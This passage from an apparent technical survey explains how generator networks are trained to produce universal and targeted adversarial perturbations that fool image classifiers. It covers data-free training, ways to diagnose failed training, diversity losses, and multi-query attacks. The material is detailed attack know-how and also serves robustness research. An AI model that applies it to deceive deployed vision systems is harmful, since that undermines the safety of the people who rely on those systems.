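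Direct search can work with much less data than training a generator. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports that SV-UAP, a direct search method, achieved a fooling rate above 60% using only 64 images. Someone who has few images and needs only one pattern is probably better off without a generator.

The length of training also varies widely. The table includes the Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) of Zhang, Li and colleagues, which bases its loss on the surrogate's internal features. The number of updates depends on the batch size.

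| Generator | Images | Passes | Images shown in total | Batch size | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAG | 10,000 | 60–70 | 600,000–700,000 | 32 | about 20,000 |
| UAN | 40,000 | 150 | 6 million | 64 | about 94,000 |
| BIA | 1.2 million | 1 | 1.2 million | 16 | 75,000 |

BIA passes about twice as many images through the surrogate as NAG does, but makes nearly four times as many updates because its batches are smaller. It never repeats a photograph, so the generator has little opportunity to memorise individual images. Avoiding repeats matters more for BIA than for NAG or the UAN, whose generators never receive the photographs as input.

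The UAN may have trained on more images than it needed (6 million, counting repeats), because its scale factor starts small and the early passes train weak patterns. It showed hardly any overfitting. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the error rates of all three ImageNet classifiers differed by less than one percentage point between the 40,000 training images and 10,000 held-out ones.

A held-out set is also useful for deciding when to stop training. Mopuri and colleagues kept 1,000 images for this and stopped at the best fooling rate. At that size, a measured rate of 87% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so small differences between passes may be chance. The best of many measurements also tends to be slightly too high, so the final rate should be measured on other images.

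### Training without real images

An attacker may have the classifier but none of the images it trained on. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, synthesised substitutes from the classifier itself:

1. Start with an image of random noise and choose a class.
2. Change the pixels by gradient steps to raise the classifier's score for that class. Along the way, slightly rotate, scale, crop and recolour the image, and add noise, so that the result does not depend on exact pixel positions.
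3. Stop when the classifier's confidence reaches a level drawn at random between 0.55 and 0.99, which gives a mixture of easy and difficult images.
4. Repeat until there are ten images for each of the 1,000 classes.

The method raises the chosen class's score before the softmax rather than its probability after it, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, which often produces an image with few features of the chosen class. The finished images contain recognisable fragments of objects in various places and orientations, but they do not look like photographs.

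These 10,000 images then replace the photographs in the training step, with the same fooling loss, code length and budget as NAG. Comparing the two sets of fooling rates therefore shows fairly directly how much training on real photographs helps. Each generator is tested on the classifier it was trained against.

| Classifier | Real photographs (NAG) | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.10% | 92.37% |
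| CaffeNet | 96.44% | 89.04% |
| VGG-16 | 77.57% | 71.59% |
| VGG-19 | 83.78% | 72.84% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.37% | 75.28% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.24% | 60.72% |

Random noise with the same budget fooled these classifiers on only 8% to 13% of images, so synthesised images are clearly useful for training the generator. But training on them instead of photographs lowers the fooling rate by 2 percentage points on VGG-F and by as much as 27 on ResNet-152. On ResNet-152, 10,000 synthesised images worked about as well as 1,000 photographs, with which NAG reached a fooling rate of 61.54%.

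Newer data-free methods achieve higher fooling rates, though some don't use a generator. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) optimises a single universal pattern directly. Different regions of such a pattern look like different objects to a classifier, so the method adds the current pattern to random noise, crops random regions, enlarges them to full size and trains on them. Its average fooling rate over five classifiers was 89.95%, compared with 73.89% for the generator trained on synthesised images. On ResNet-152 it was 85.65%, almost as high as NAG's rate with photographs.

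Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of synthesised images to overfitting to the surrogate. That may explain poor transfer, but not the low rate on ResNet-152, where surrogate and victim are the same network. There, the synthesised images must differ from photographs in ways that affect which patterns work. The enlarged regions could also be used to train a generator, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

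They also try to give more weight to images that resist the pattern, as NAG's loss does through its slope. However, their printed formula puts the weight inside a logarithm, as log(weight × activation). This equals log(weight) + log(activation), so the weight has no effect on the gradient if the program treats it as a constant. Anyone reusing the method should check where the code applies the weight.

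### Recognising failed training

A low fooling rate can mean that the classifier is robust or that training went wrong. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) identified two previously unknown failures of gradient-based attacks that affected many popular implementations and earlier evaluations. They also proposed six indicators that detect failures automatically. Generator training relies on the same gradients, so it can fail in similar ways, and it can also fail in ways that these attacks don't.

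Input normalisation is easy to get wrong. For PyTorch's ImageNet classifiers, the program needs to take pixel values between 0 and 1, subtract a mean of 0.485, 0.456 or 0.406, and divide by 0.229, 0.224 or 0.225, depending on the colour channel. Zhang, Li and colleagues list these constants. If the program skips this step, the surrogate misclassifies many clean images. The error is not visible in NAG's loss, which only compares the surrogate's predictions with each other, but it can be detected by measuring the surrogate's accuracy on clean images before training.

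The order of limiting the perturbation and normalising the image also matters. A budget of 10 levels is 0.039 on the scale from 0 to 1. If the program applies this limit after normalisation, the red channel can change by only 0.039 × 0.229, or 2.3 levels, and the attack looks much weaker than it is.

The loss can become infinite when the classifier is very confident. If the original label's score is about 17 higher than all the others, q rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes both −log(1 − q) and −log(−log q) infinite. Computing the loss from the scores instead of the rounded probability avoids this.

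A pattern can succeed with most of its values at the limit, as the ℓ∞ patterns of Poursaeed and colleagues did. This saturation becomes a problem when the values reach the limit early and tanh passes back too little gradient to change them. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues, which clips instead of using tanh, measures the pattern's saturation and adjusts the pattern when saturation exceeds a set threshold.

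| Visible sign | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The fooling rate on ImageNet stays near 10% with a budget of 10 | The patterns work no better than noise, often because no gradient reaches the generator | Noise results of Mopuri, Uppala and Babu; chain rule |
| The loss becomes infinite or undefined | q has rounded to 1 | Formulas of both logarithmic losses |
| The loss keeps falling but the fooling rate does not rise | Images that are already fooled dominate the gradient | Slope of the negative cross-entropy |
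| Nearly all values reach ±ε early, and the pattern stops changing while the loss is still high | Tanh is saturated | Slope of tanh; saturation check of Lee and colleagues |
| Accuracy on clean images is far below the published figure | Input normalisation is missing or wrong | Constants listed by Zhang, Li and colleagues |
| The largest change is about 2 levels when the budget is 10 | The program applies the budget after normalisation | The same constants |
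| The fooling rate is much higher on training images than on held-out ones | There are too few training images | Gap of under one point with 40,000 images in Hayes and Danezis |
| The fooling rate drops after a discriminator joins the training | The weight α is too high, or the pattern has no room for realism | Result of Poursaeed and colleagues; AdvGAN's objective |

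## Whether different codes give different patterns

A generator can have a high fooling rate and still output the same pattern for every code. GAN researchers call this mode collapse. It defeats the main purpose of training a universal generator, which is to produce many patterns.

### Why a generator may ignore its code

The fooling loss measures how well each pattern works, not how much the patterns differ. Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, express the consequence as an inequality. Take one image x with the label y, and let p be any probability distribution over perturbations within the budget. If L is the classifier's loss, which the attack tries to raise, then

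E over δ drawn from p [ L(x + δ, y) ] ≤ max over δ of L(x + δ, y).

An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so no mixture of perturbations beats the single best one. The same holds for universal patterns if L is the average loss over all images.

The inequality allows variety, because a mixture of equally good patterns also reaches the maximum. But nothing in the loss keeps these patterns different, and the generator's continuity can make them more similar. Codes between any two codes give intermediate patterns. If those are weaker, training can lower the average loss by making the patterns from the original two codes more alike.

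Dong and colleagues wanted varied perturbations for adversarial training, so they added a reward for entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels and pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, their perturbations for the same image were on average 1.95 apart in ℓ2 distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD from random starting points. The two attacks were about equally strong. For comparison, two random patterns with every value at plus or minus 8 levels would be about 2.46 apart.

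Calculating entropy requires a formula for the probability of each output. A generator with a random code has no such formula, so Dong and colleagues maximised a lower bound on the entropy in that case.

Poursaeed and colleagues wrote that changing the input pattern produces diverse universal perturbations. But they trained their universal generator on one fixed noise input, as *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also describes, so its training gives no reason to expect another input to produce a different pattern that works equally well.

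### NAG's shuffled batch

NAG uses a simpler remedy than entropy. Mopuri and colleagues add two different patterns to each image and reward the generator when the surrogate's outputs differ:

1. Draw one code per image and add each resulting pattern to its own image.
2. Shuffle the patterns so that none stays with its image, and add them to the clean images again.
3. Pass both versions through the surrogate and measure the distance between the two outputs for each image.

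The diversity loss is

L_d = − Σ d( f(x_n + δ_n), f(x_n + δ_n′) ),

where δ_n′ is the pattern that image n receives after the shuffle and f is the surrogate's list of class probabilities. The distance d is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The full loss is L_f + λ · L_d, where L_f is the fooling loss and λ is normally 1. The image is the same in both versions, so any difference between the outputs must come from the patterns.

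In a batch of two images, the shuffle can only swap the two patterns. Suppose the images show a viper and a teapot, and the surrogate gives these probabilities:

| Image and pattern | Viper | Teapot | Hyena | Hamper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viper + δ₁ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Teapot + δ₂ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Viper + δ₂, after the swap | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Teapot + δ₁, after the swap | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

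The cosine distance is 0.74 for the viper and 0.36 for the teapot, so the average diversity loss is −0.55. The fooling loss uses only the first two rows and is the average of −log 0.9 and −log 0.8, or 0.16. The total loss is therefore −0.39.

If the generator output δ₁ for both codes, the fooling loss would still be 0.16, but the diversity loss would be zero, so the total would also be 0.16. The two generators therefore have the same fooling loss, but the varied one has a lower total loss.

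This example averages both terms over the batch. The published formula sums the distances, but the fooling loss is written for a single image. Summing one term and averaging the other would multiply the summed term's relative weight by the batch size, so this is worth checking in the code when reimplementing NAG.

The distance is also large when one pattern fools the surrogate and the other does not. Suppose δ₁ lowers the original label's probability to 0.1 and raises another label's to 0.9, while δ₂ leaves them at 0.9 and 0.1. The distance is then 0.78 and the average fooling loss is 1.20. Two copies of the strong pattern give a total of 0.11. The mixed pair's total is worse with a diversity weight of 1, at 0.42, but much better with a weight of 10, at −6.6. A heavy diversity weight can therefore make the total loss lower for a strong and a weak pattern together than for two copies of the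 strong one.

### What the extra variety costs

Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators with different diversity weights against ResNet-50. To measure variety, they added patterns to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and counted the fewest labels, out of 1,000, that together accounted for 95% of the predictions.

| Diversity weight λ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
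|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |

Raising the weight of the diversity term from 0.1 to 1 added 62 labels and lowered the fooling rate by 2.4 percentage points. Raising it from 1 to 10 added only 33 labels and lowered the rate by 10.4 points, so 1 is a sensible default. The experiment did not include a weight of zero, so it does not show whether the generator would collapse without the term.

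The label count can also rise because the attack gets weaker. An image keeps its original label when the pattern fails to fool the network, and the validation set has 50 images of every class. At a fooling rate of 76.26%, nearly 24% of the images keep their labels. If those images were spread evenly over the classes, covering 95% of predictions would take at least 789 labels, more than twice the reported number. So either the unchanged images come mostly from a minority of classes, or the count leaves them out. If the count includes them, part of the rise from 253 to 348 may come from weaker patterns rather than more varied ones. Counting only the images whose labels changed would avoid this problem.

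Code length had little effect on the fooling rate, but the patterns from 10-number codes looked more varied than those from codes of 50 or 100. This is surprising because a longer code allows variation in more directions. It may happen because the diversity term only compares pairs of random codes, and a generator can separate most pairs using just a few directions. Mopuri and colleagues judged the variety by eye, so the result is only a weak reason to prefer short codes.

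They also tested which layer of the surrogate to use for the distance. The classifier was VGG-F, and each version had ten training runs.

| Layer and distance | Mean fooling rate | Standard deviation over runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth convolutional layer, Euclidean | 93.86% | 0.06 points |
| Fifth convolutional layer, Euclidean | 94.80% | 0.07 points |
| Class probabilities, cosine | 93.57% | 0.11 points |

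The fifth layer gave the best fooling rate by about one point, but Mopuri and colleagues chose the class probabilities because those patterns looked more varied. This choice also limits the reward for variety, since the cosine distance between two lists of probabilities is never more than 1. Euclidean distance between feature maps has no such limit, so the same λ can reward variety much more strongly.

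### Moving from one code to another

Mopuri and colleagues interpolated between two random codes, generating a pattern from each of ten points on the line between them. With the generator trained against GoogLeNet, the circles in the first pattern had faded by the fourth, while curtain-like folds appeared in the third and later gave way to waves. The fooling rate stayed high along the whole line. A generator trained against ResNet-152 behaved the same way.

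The evidence against collapse is that the patterns at the two ends of the line look different. The smooth change between them is not evidence, because a network built from continuous layers normally changes its output smoothly when its input does. A collapsed generator would also pass that part of the test, and its fooling rate would be constant. The steady fooling rate shows that the codes in between are usable too, at least on the lines tested.

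### A generator with no diversity term

The UAN's loss has no diversity term. Hayes and Danezis trained one version with a fixed code and another with fresh random codes to test whether producing many patterns weakened the attack. Both versions attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers under the ℓ∞ budget.

| Classifier | Error rate, fixed code | Error rate, fresh codes |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 76.0% | 75.0% |
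| ResNet-101 | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| VGG-19 | 66.1% | 66.6% |

The success rates are nearly equal, so training with fresh codes barely weakens the attack. But a generator whose patterns did not depend on the code would give the same result. Showing that variety need not weaken the attack therefore also requires separate evidence that the patterns vary.

Hayes and Danezis compared the patterns from two different codes throughout training on ImageNet against VGG-19. They used the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between pixel values, and the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The SSIM started low and then rose but never exceeded 0.8, while the MSE kept increasing.

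An SSIM below 0.8 rules out complete collapse. If two patterns have the same mean and contrast, SSIM is roughly their correlation, and at a correlation of 0.8 the norm of their difference is 63% of the norm of either pattern. But Hayes and Danezis call the similarity high, so the patterns may be variants of one basic pattern. The rising MSE is little evidence of variety, because doubling the strength of both patterns quadruples it without changing their shapes.

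Batch normalisation may help explain why the UAN did not collapse. In the UAN's dense layers, it rescales each unit by how much that unit varies over the batch. If every image in the batch has its own code, small differences between codes become larger before they reach the last layer. The differences then persist unless the network learns small weights that cancel them.

### Labels, patterns and coverage

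A wide spread of predicted labels does not prove that the patterns themselves vary. On VGG-F, NAG's patterns spread 95% of predictions over 257 labels, compared with 173 for the direct search of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Mopuri and colleagues attribute the difference to the diversity term. But the direct search reached 173 labels without any generator, because one fixed pattern can push different images across different decision boundaries. Conversely, two very different patterns can both send most images to the same dominant label.

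The figure for NAG is an average over ten patterns. Comparing it with the count for each pattern alone would show how much the different codes contribute. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri and colleagues counted 212 labels in the same way for the generator trained on synthesised images. That generator also had a diversity term, so the term does not guarantee a particular amount of variety.

A more direct test keeps the image fixed and changes the code. In NAG's published examples, four patterns from one generator led the classifier to give the same photograph four different labels. This does not prove that the patterns differ much, because a tiny difference can change the label of an image close to several decision boundaries, so the test must also measure the distance between the patterns.

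The spread of NAG's fooling rates also shows that its patterns differ, since identical patterns would give identical rates on the same test images. Over 100 patterns for VGG-F, the fooling rate had a standard deviation of 1.84 points. When ten patterns made for VGG-F were tested on VGG-16, the fooling rate averaged 52.93%, with a standard deviation of 8.50 points. An attacker who can try several patterns on the victim can therefore gain by choosing the most effective one.

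None of these measures shows that a generator covers all effective patterns, because nobody has a full list of those patterns. A test by Hayes and Danezis suggests that full coverage is hard. They retrained a CIFAR-10 classifier on images carrying the UAN's patterns, trained a new UAN against the result, and continued for 20 rounds. In each round, the retrained classifier correctly labelled nearly all images carrying the latest patterns. But each new UAN produced patterns that fooled the retrained classifier, and the attack's success fell by only 25% between the first and last rounds.

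These new patterns may have been effective all along and missed by the earlier generators, or the retraining may have created new weaknesses. Testing each new generator's patterns on the original classifier would help distinguish these explanations. If some patterns fooled it and were far from everything the first generator could produce, that would be clear evidence that the first generator had missed effective patterns.

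### The same pattern for every image

An image-dependent generator's output can barely depend on the photograph, just as a universal generator's output can barely depend on the code. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, observed that BIA and LTP (Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations) each produced nearly the same circular texture on every photograph. Both generators are trained with a loss that pushes the surrogate's internal features away from their clean values.

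To find the cause, Nakka and Alahi examined the layer of VGG-16 that LTP attacks, which has 512 feature maps. One map changed greatly, a few changed moderately, and about 424 were largely unaffected. They synthesised images that strongly activate each of the eight most disrupted maps. The images had similar circular textures, which suggests that the attack mainly disrupts a single visual concept.

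LTP's loss is the squared distance between clean and perturbed features, which can reward large changes to a few feature values. Changing one value by 10 units adds as much to the loss as changing 100 values by 1 unit each. But this can't be the whole cause, because BIA uses a cosine measure and produces similar patterns.

NAT, short for Neuron Attack for Transferability, trains a separate generator for each feature map, which Nakka and Alahi call a neuron. The loss for the generator attacking map j is

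L_j = − ‖ f_j(x) − f_j(x′) ‖²,

where f_j is the content of that map, x the clean image and x′ the perturbed one. The other 511 maps do not enter into the loss. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train 512 generators briefly, each on about 3% of the ImageNet training images.
2. Test them on another classifier, DenseNet-121, and keep the 40 that transfer best.
3. Train those 40 on the full training set.

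The first step takes 15 minutes per generator, or 128 hours in total on a single graphics card. To attack a photograph, the attacker passes it through one or more of the 40 generators, starting with the highest-ranked.

Nakka and Alahi tested NAT on 41 ImageNet classifiers with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. Each query in the table is one perturbed version of the image tried on the victim, and the attack succeeds if any version changes the label.

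| Victims | Best earlier generator, one query | NAT, one query | NAT, 10 queries | NAT, 40 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% (LTP) | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 transformers | 18.9% (BIA) | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4% (LTP) | 53.6% | 74.1% | 79.1% |

The attack also worked on classifiers for other kinds of images. Nine networks that identify bird species, aircraft or car models averaged 90.8% accuracy on clean images. One NAT query reduced this to 40.9%, compared with 44.1% for FACL, the best earlier generator in this test. Ten queries reduced it to 18.0%.

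Nakka and Alahi describe large gains with fewer than ten queries, although the averages they list are for exactly ten. The gains level off after about 20 queries. Only the single-query figures can be fairly compared with the earlier generators, which had one attempt per image. NAG could also make ten attempts by drawing ten codes, but the experiment did not include it.

The results for several queries also give a rough measure of how varied the patterns are. If ten patterns each fooled a transformer on 25% of images and their successes were independent, at least one would work on 94% of images. If the patterns were identical, the figure would be 25%. The measured 44.9% is between the two, closer to the lower. Some photographs are probably hard to perturb with any pattern, so similar generators probably don't explain all of the overlap. Nakka and Alahi acknowledge, though, that some of the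 40 may attack similar concepts.

One of the 40 generators supports the paper's explanation of the earlier attacks. The generator for map 241 produces a texture much like those of LTP and BIA. Its average fooling rate on twelve of the convolutional victims was 68.1%, close to LTP's 70.6%, although LTP's loss covers the whole layer. The generator for map 391 did much better and was the best of the 40 on 23 of the 41 victims.

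DenseNet-121 was used to select the generators and was also one of the victims, but this overlap had little effect. With VGG-16 used for selection instead, the 40-query fooling rate on convolutional networks was still 95.6%. A more basic limitation is that NAT gets its variety from having many generators, and its loss doesn't require any one of them to adapt its texture to the photograph.

### Spreading attention across codes

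The Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA), from Kim, Hong and Yoon's *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2022), gives a single generator both a photograph and a code. The generator is a small U-Net that receives the same 16-number code at each of its three downsampling stages. Kim and colleagues warn that the generator may learn to ignore the code, so they add a reward for using it.

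The reward depends on the surrogate's attention, which shows the features that support its decision. To calculate attention, ADA takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer and multiplies each by the average gradient of the true class's score with respect to that map. A map therefore counts for more if it is active and affects the score. The diversity term is

L_div = ‖ A(x₁) − A(x₂) ‖ / ‖ z₁ − z₂ ‖,

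where x₁ and x₂ are the same photograph perturbed with the codes z₁ and z₂, and A is the attention. Training maximises this ratio. If the codes are 5 apart and the attention differs by 10, the ratio is 2. Codes only 1 apart reach the same ratio with a difference of 2, so the term also rewards variety between nearby codes. Two further terms reward misclassification and a change from the clean image's attention.

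Kim and colleagues tested whether it matters where the generator's outputs differ. They used Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 levels, and the averaged predictions of four other classifiers as the victim.

| What the diversity term compares | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 74.8% |
| Feature maps | 82.5% |
| Attention | 85.9% |

All three versions reward variety, but patterns with different pixels can still affect the classifier in the same way. ADA also normalises each attention map so that a few strong maps do not dominate, which addresses the kind of concentration Nakka and Alahi found in LTP. Removing this step lowered the success rate from 85.9% to 82.9%.

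In NAG's test on the surrogate, every increase in the diversity weight lowered the fooling rate. In ADA, increasing the weight up to 1,000 generally improved transfer to other classifiers, and only the highest weight tested, 10,000, reduced it. The two results are compatible because a pattern that is less specialised to the surrogate can fool it less often but transfer better to other classifiers.

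Kim and colleagues also used adversarial training as an indirect test of variety. They trained Inception-v3 on perturbed images from Caltech101, a set of object images in 101 classes. The classifier's average accuracy under four attacks was 88.3% when the generator's loss included the diversity term and 85.0% when it did not. But they computed those attacks on an undefended classifier, so the results do not show how well the trained classifiers would resist attacks aimed directly at them.

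## Choosing the wrong label: generators for targeted attacks

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs the one the attacker chose. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, measured both outcomes for the same perturbations. They trained a generator against VGG-16 to get every photograph classified as "sea lion", with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, and tested it on 50,000 photographs.

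| Classifier | Label changed | Label changed to "sea lion" |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (surrogate) | 95.3% | 83.5% |
| VGG-19 | 90.1% | 38.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 35.2% | 0.1% |

On ResNet-152, the perturbations still changed a third of the labels, but almost never to the target. An untargeted perturbation can push an image out of its current label's region in many directions, while a targeted one has to push it into one specific region, whose position differs between classifiers. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, blame this difference for the poor transfer of attacks that rely on the surrogate's class boundaries. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an iterative attack with a budget of 16 reached its target for 99.9% of images on the surrogate, Inception-v3, but for at most 1% on each of six other classifiers.

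### Losses for a chosen label

The usual targeted loss is the cross-entropy with the target class t in place of the true label:

L = −log p_t,

where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the target class on the perturbed image. The slope on the target's score has a magnitude of 0.99 at p_t = 0.01 and 0.10 at p_t = 0.9, so training concentrates on images that are still far from the target. Poursaeed and colleagues minimise the logarithm of this loss, as in their least-likely-class attack, which moves most of the push to images that have nearly reached the target.

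The targeted margin loss reverses the comparison in the loss of Hayes and Danezis, so that the target's score s_t has to overtake the highest score among the other classes:

L = max( max over i ≠ t of s_i − s_t, −κ ).

If the target class scores 4 and the highest-scoring other class scores 9, the loss is 5. Training raises the target's score and lowers the other class's score until the target leads by a margin κ. A κ above zero makes more sense for transfer, because a narrow lead on one classifier can easily disappear on another.

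The Logit attack is an iterative method that maximises s_t. The slope of this objective is always 1, whereas the slope of the cross-entropy shrinks to 0.001 at p_t = 0.999, so the attack can keep raising s_t over hundreds of steps.

### One generator per class

Against Inception-v3 with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, the targeted generators of Poursaeed and colleagues had average success rates over ten target classes of 52.0% for universal perturbations and 89.1% for image-dependent ones. These are 31 and 9 percentage points below the untargeted rates. A universal perturbation must work on every photograph with the same pattern, while an image-dependent generator can adapt the pattern to each photograph.

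The success rate also depends on the target class. Universal patterns reached 74.1% for "soccer ball", 63.6% for "knot", 62.2% for "teapot" and 61.8% for "finch". If these four were among the ten classes, the other six averaged 43%. Image-dependent perturbations reached 95.0% for "knot" and 90.6% for "teapot".

Like the universal patterns, the image-dependent perturbations contain shapes that resemble the target class, but they mix these with features of the photograph. To test whether classifiers recognise these shapes without the photograph, Yang and colleagues trained a generator against Inception-v3, stretched its perturbations to the full range of pixel values, and gave them alone to other classifiers. The mean confidence in the target class was 46% for DenseNet-201, 44% for Inception-v4 and 35% for ResNet-152. For perturbations from an iterative attack, it was below 1%. The generator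 had in effect learned to produce a faint picture of the target class. Yang and colleagues suggest that such pictures transfer because classifiers trained on the same data use similar features for the same class.

### Matching the target class without labels

The method of Naseer and colleagues, called TTP, uses real images of the target class instead of its label. It compares the surrogate's outputs for perturbed photographs, P′, with its outputs for images of the target class, Q, after turning both into probabilities. The loss is

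L = KL(P′ ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P′),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose real fire trucks give the probabilities 0.7 for "fire truck", 0.2 for "ambulance" and 0.1 for "bus". A perturbed image with the same three probabilities has a loss of zero. One with 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.14, although its cross-entropy for "fire truck" is the same. TTP therefore also trains the generator to match the target class's probabilities for the less likely labels.

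The full loss has two more terms. One repeats the comparison for rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured photographs, so that the target's features survive such changes. The other compares similarities within a batch and makes the perturbed images and their altered versions resemble each other as much as real images of the target class do.

TTP needs no class labels from the surrogate, but it does need images of the target class. Naseer and colleagues used 1,300 for each target. With a surrogate that had learned its features without labels, their attack transferred better than two earlier generators that relied on labelled classes. This result is evidence against a claim in *Towards Transferable Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) that features alone are not sensitive enough to the target label.

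These were the average success rates on four classifiers other than the surrogate, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten target classes. CDA is the 2019 generator from *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*.

| Generator | Surrogate VGG-19 | Surrogate ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Poursaeed and colleagues | 11.4% | 64.2% |
| CDA | 11.6% | 69.4% |
| TTP | 37.9% | 79.7% |

The choice of surrogate made a larger difference than the choice of loss. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024) later found that results also depended on the surrogate in *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, TTP had an average success rate of 60.1% on six other classifiers, compared with 35.1% for the generator of Poursaeed and colleagues. With Inception-v3, TTP had the lower rate, 31.1% compared with 36.2%.

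### The cost of a thousand classes

All these methods need a separate generator for each target class. Covering the 1,000 ImageNet classes with ResNet generators of 4.8 million weights each would take 4.8 billion weights, which fill about 19 gigabytes. Training the generators is a greater burden than storing them. TTP trains each one with 20 passes over 50,000 photographs, so a generator processes a million images and the full set would process a billion. At the speed Nakka and Alahi reported for their generators, this would take one graphics card roughly nine months.

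A class-conditional generator takes the target class as a second input. In each training step, the program draws a random target class c for every photograph x and trains the generator to minimise the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction for x + G(x, c) and c. After training, an attacker can change the target by changing c, without retraining the generator.

One generator can cover only a limited number of classes well. An early network called MAN covered all 1,000, but its developers found that so many classes made transfer harder. Yang and colleagues instead divided the classes among 20 generators, 50 to each. They grouped dissimilar classes together, judging similarity by each class's weights in the surrogate's last layer. When they grouped similar classes, the training loss fell less and the perturbations transferred worse.

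With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, the 20 generators succeeded on an average of 29.1% of images across six other classifiers, compared with 2.5% for the best of seven iterative attacks. A single generator for only eight classes averaged 51.1%, but those classes may also have been easier targets than average.

### Class labels and text

C-GSP, the generator by Yang and colleagues, takes the target class as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other. A small dense network turns this into a shorter vector. The generator copies the shorter vector to every spatial position, producing a stack of constant maps, and joins these to the encoder's feature maps of the photograph. The remaining layers process the combined stack.

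The next convolution turns constant maps into constant values, except near the edges, so the class information adds the same number at every other position in a given output map. This affects which features the generator produces, but their positions have to come from the photograph and the later layers.

C-GSP did better than eight separate CDA generators, which averaged 45.1% on the same six classifiers. But C-GSP also limits its output with tanh instead of clipping and smooths its perturbations during training, so the comparison does not show that sharing a generator helps. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to these two differences.

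Fang and colleagues argue that a one-hot vector contains nothing about what a class looks like, so the generator can learn about the class only from the surrogate. Their generator, CGNC, uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns the phrase "a photo of a sea lion" into 512 numbers, and descriptions with related meanings generally get similar numbers. CGNC uses them in two places:

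- **Encoder:** A small network reduces the 512 numbers to 16. CGNC joins these to the photograph's feature maps as constant maps, and does so again after further shrinking.
- **Decoder:** Cross-attention layers combine the original 512 numbers with the decoder's features.

An ablation with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and eight target classes separates these changes. The averages cover four other classifiers.

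| Version of CGNC | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| One-hot labels, no cross-attention | 57.4% |
| CLIP text, no cross-attention | 59.2% |
| CLIP text and cross-attention | 65.4% |

Replacing labels with text added less than 2 percentage points, while cross-attention added more than 6. The experiment did not include cross-attention with one-hot labels, so the larger gain may not depend on CLIP.

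The published formula gives another reason for doubt. Cross-attention normally compares each position in the image with several text vectors and takes a weighted average of them. Here each image has only one text vector, so if the program handles each image separately, that vector's weight is always 1. Every position then receives the same class information, whatever the photograph shows. The layers would only give the class a second, more direct route into the decoder.

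### Two-dimensional class information

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, object that one-hot labels and CLIP embeddings are both lists of numbers with no spatial structure. They found that C-GSP and CGNC perturbations for the target "barometer" lacked the pointer and the scale markings, and that for "fig", the fruit appeared mostly near the edges of the image. Different classifiers may rely on different details in different places, so Liu and colleagues want the perturbation to contain many complete features of the target.

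The 2D-TGAF generator turns the target label into four 64 × 64 maps by passing it through parts of Stable Diffusion 2, a text-to-image model. These maps can represent an object's layout as well as its identity. The generator resizes the maps and joins them to the photograph's features between the encoder and the decoder, first with a convolution and then with attention layers.

The second change is masking. During training, the program divides each perturbation into nine irregular blocks and sets two of them, chosen at random, to zero. The remaining blocks still have to produce the target label, which encourages the generator to repeat the target's features across the image.

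The table gives average success rates on six classifiers other than the surrogate, with eight target classes, 1,000 photographs and a budget of 16.

| Generator | Surrogate Inception-v3 | Surrogate ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| C-GSP, figures of Yang and colleagues | 51.1% | 47.0% |
| C-GSP, figures of Fang and colleagues | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| CGNC | 52.8% | 58.4% |
| 2D-TGAF with a CLIP vector instead of maps | 62.7% | 59.9% |
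| 2D-TGAF | 68.9% | 64.3% |

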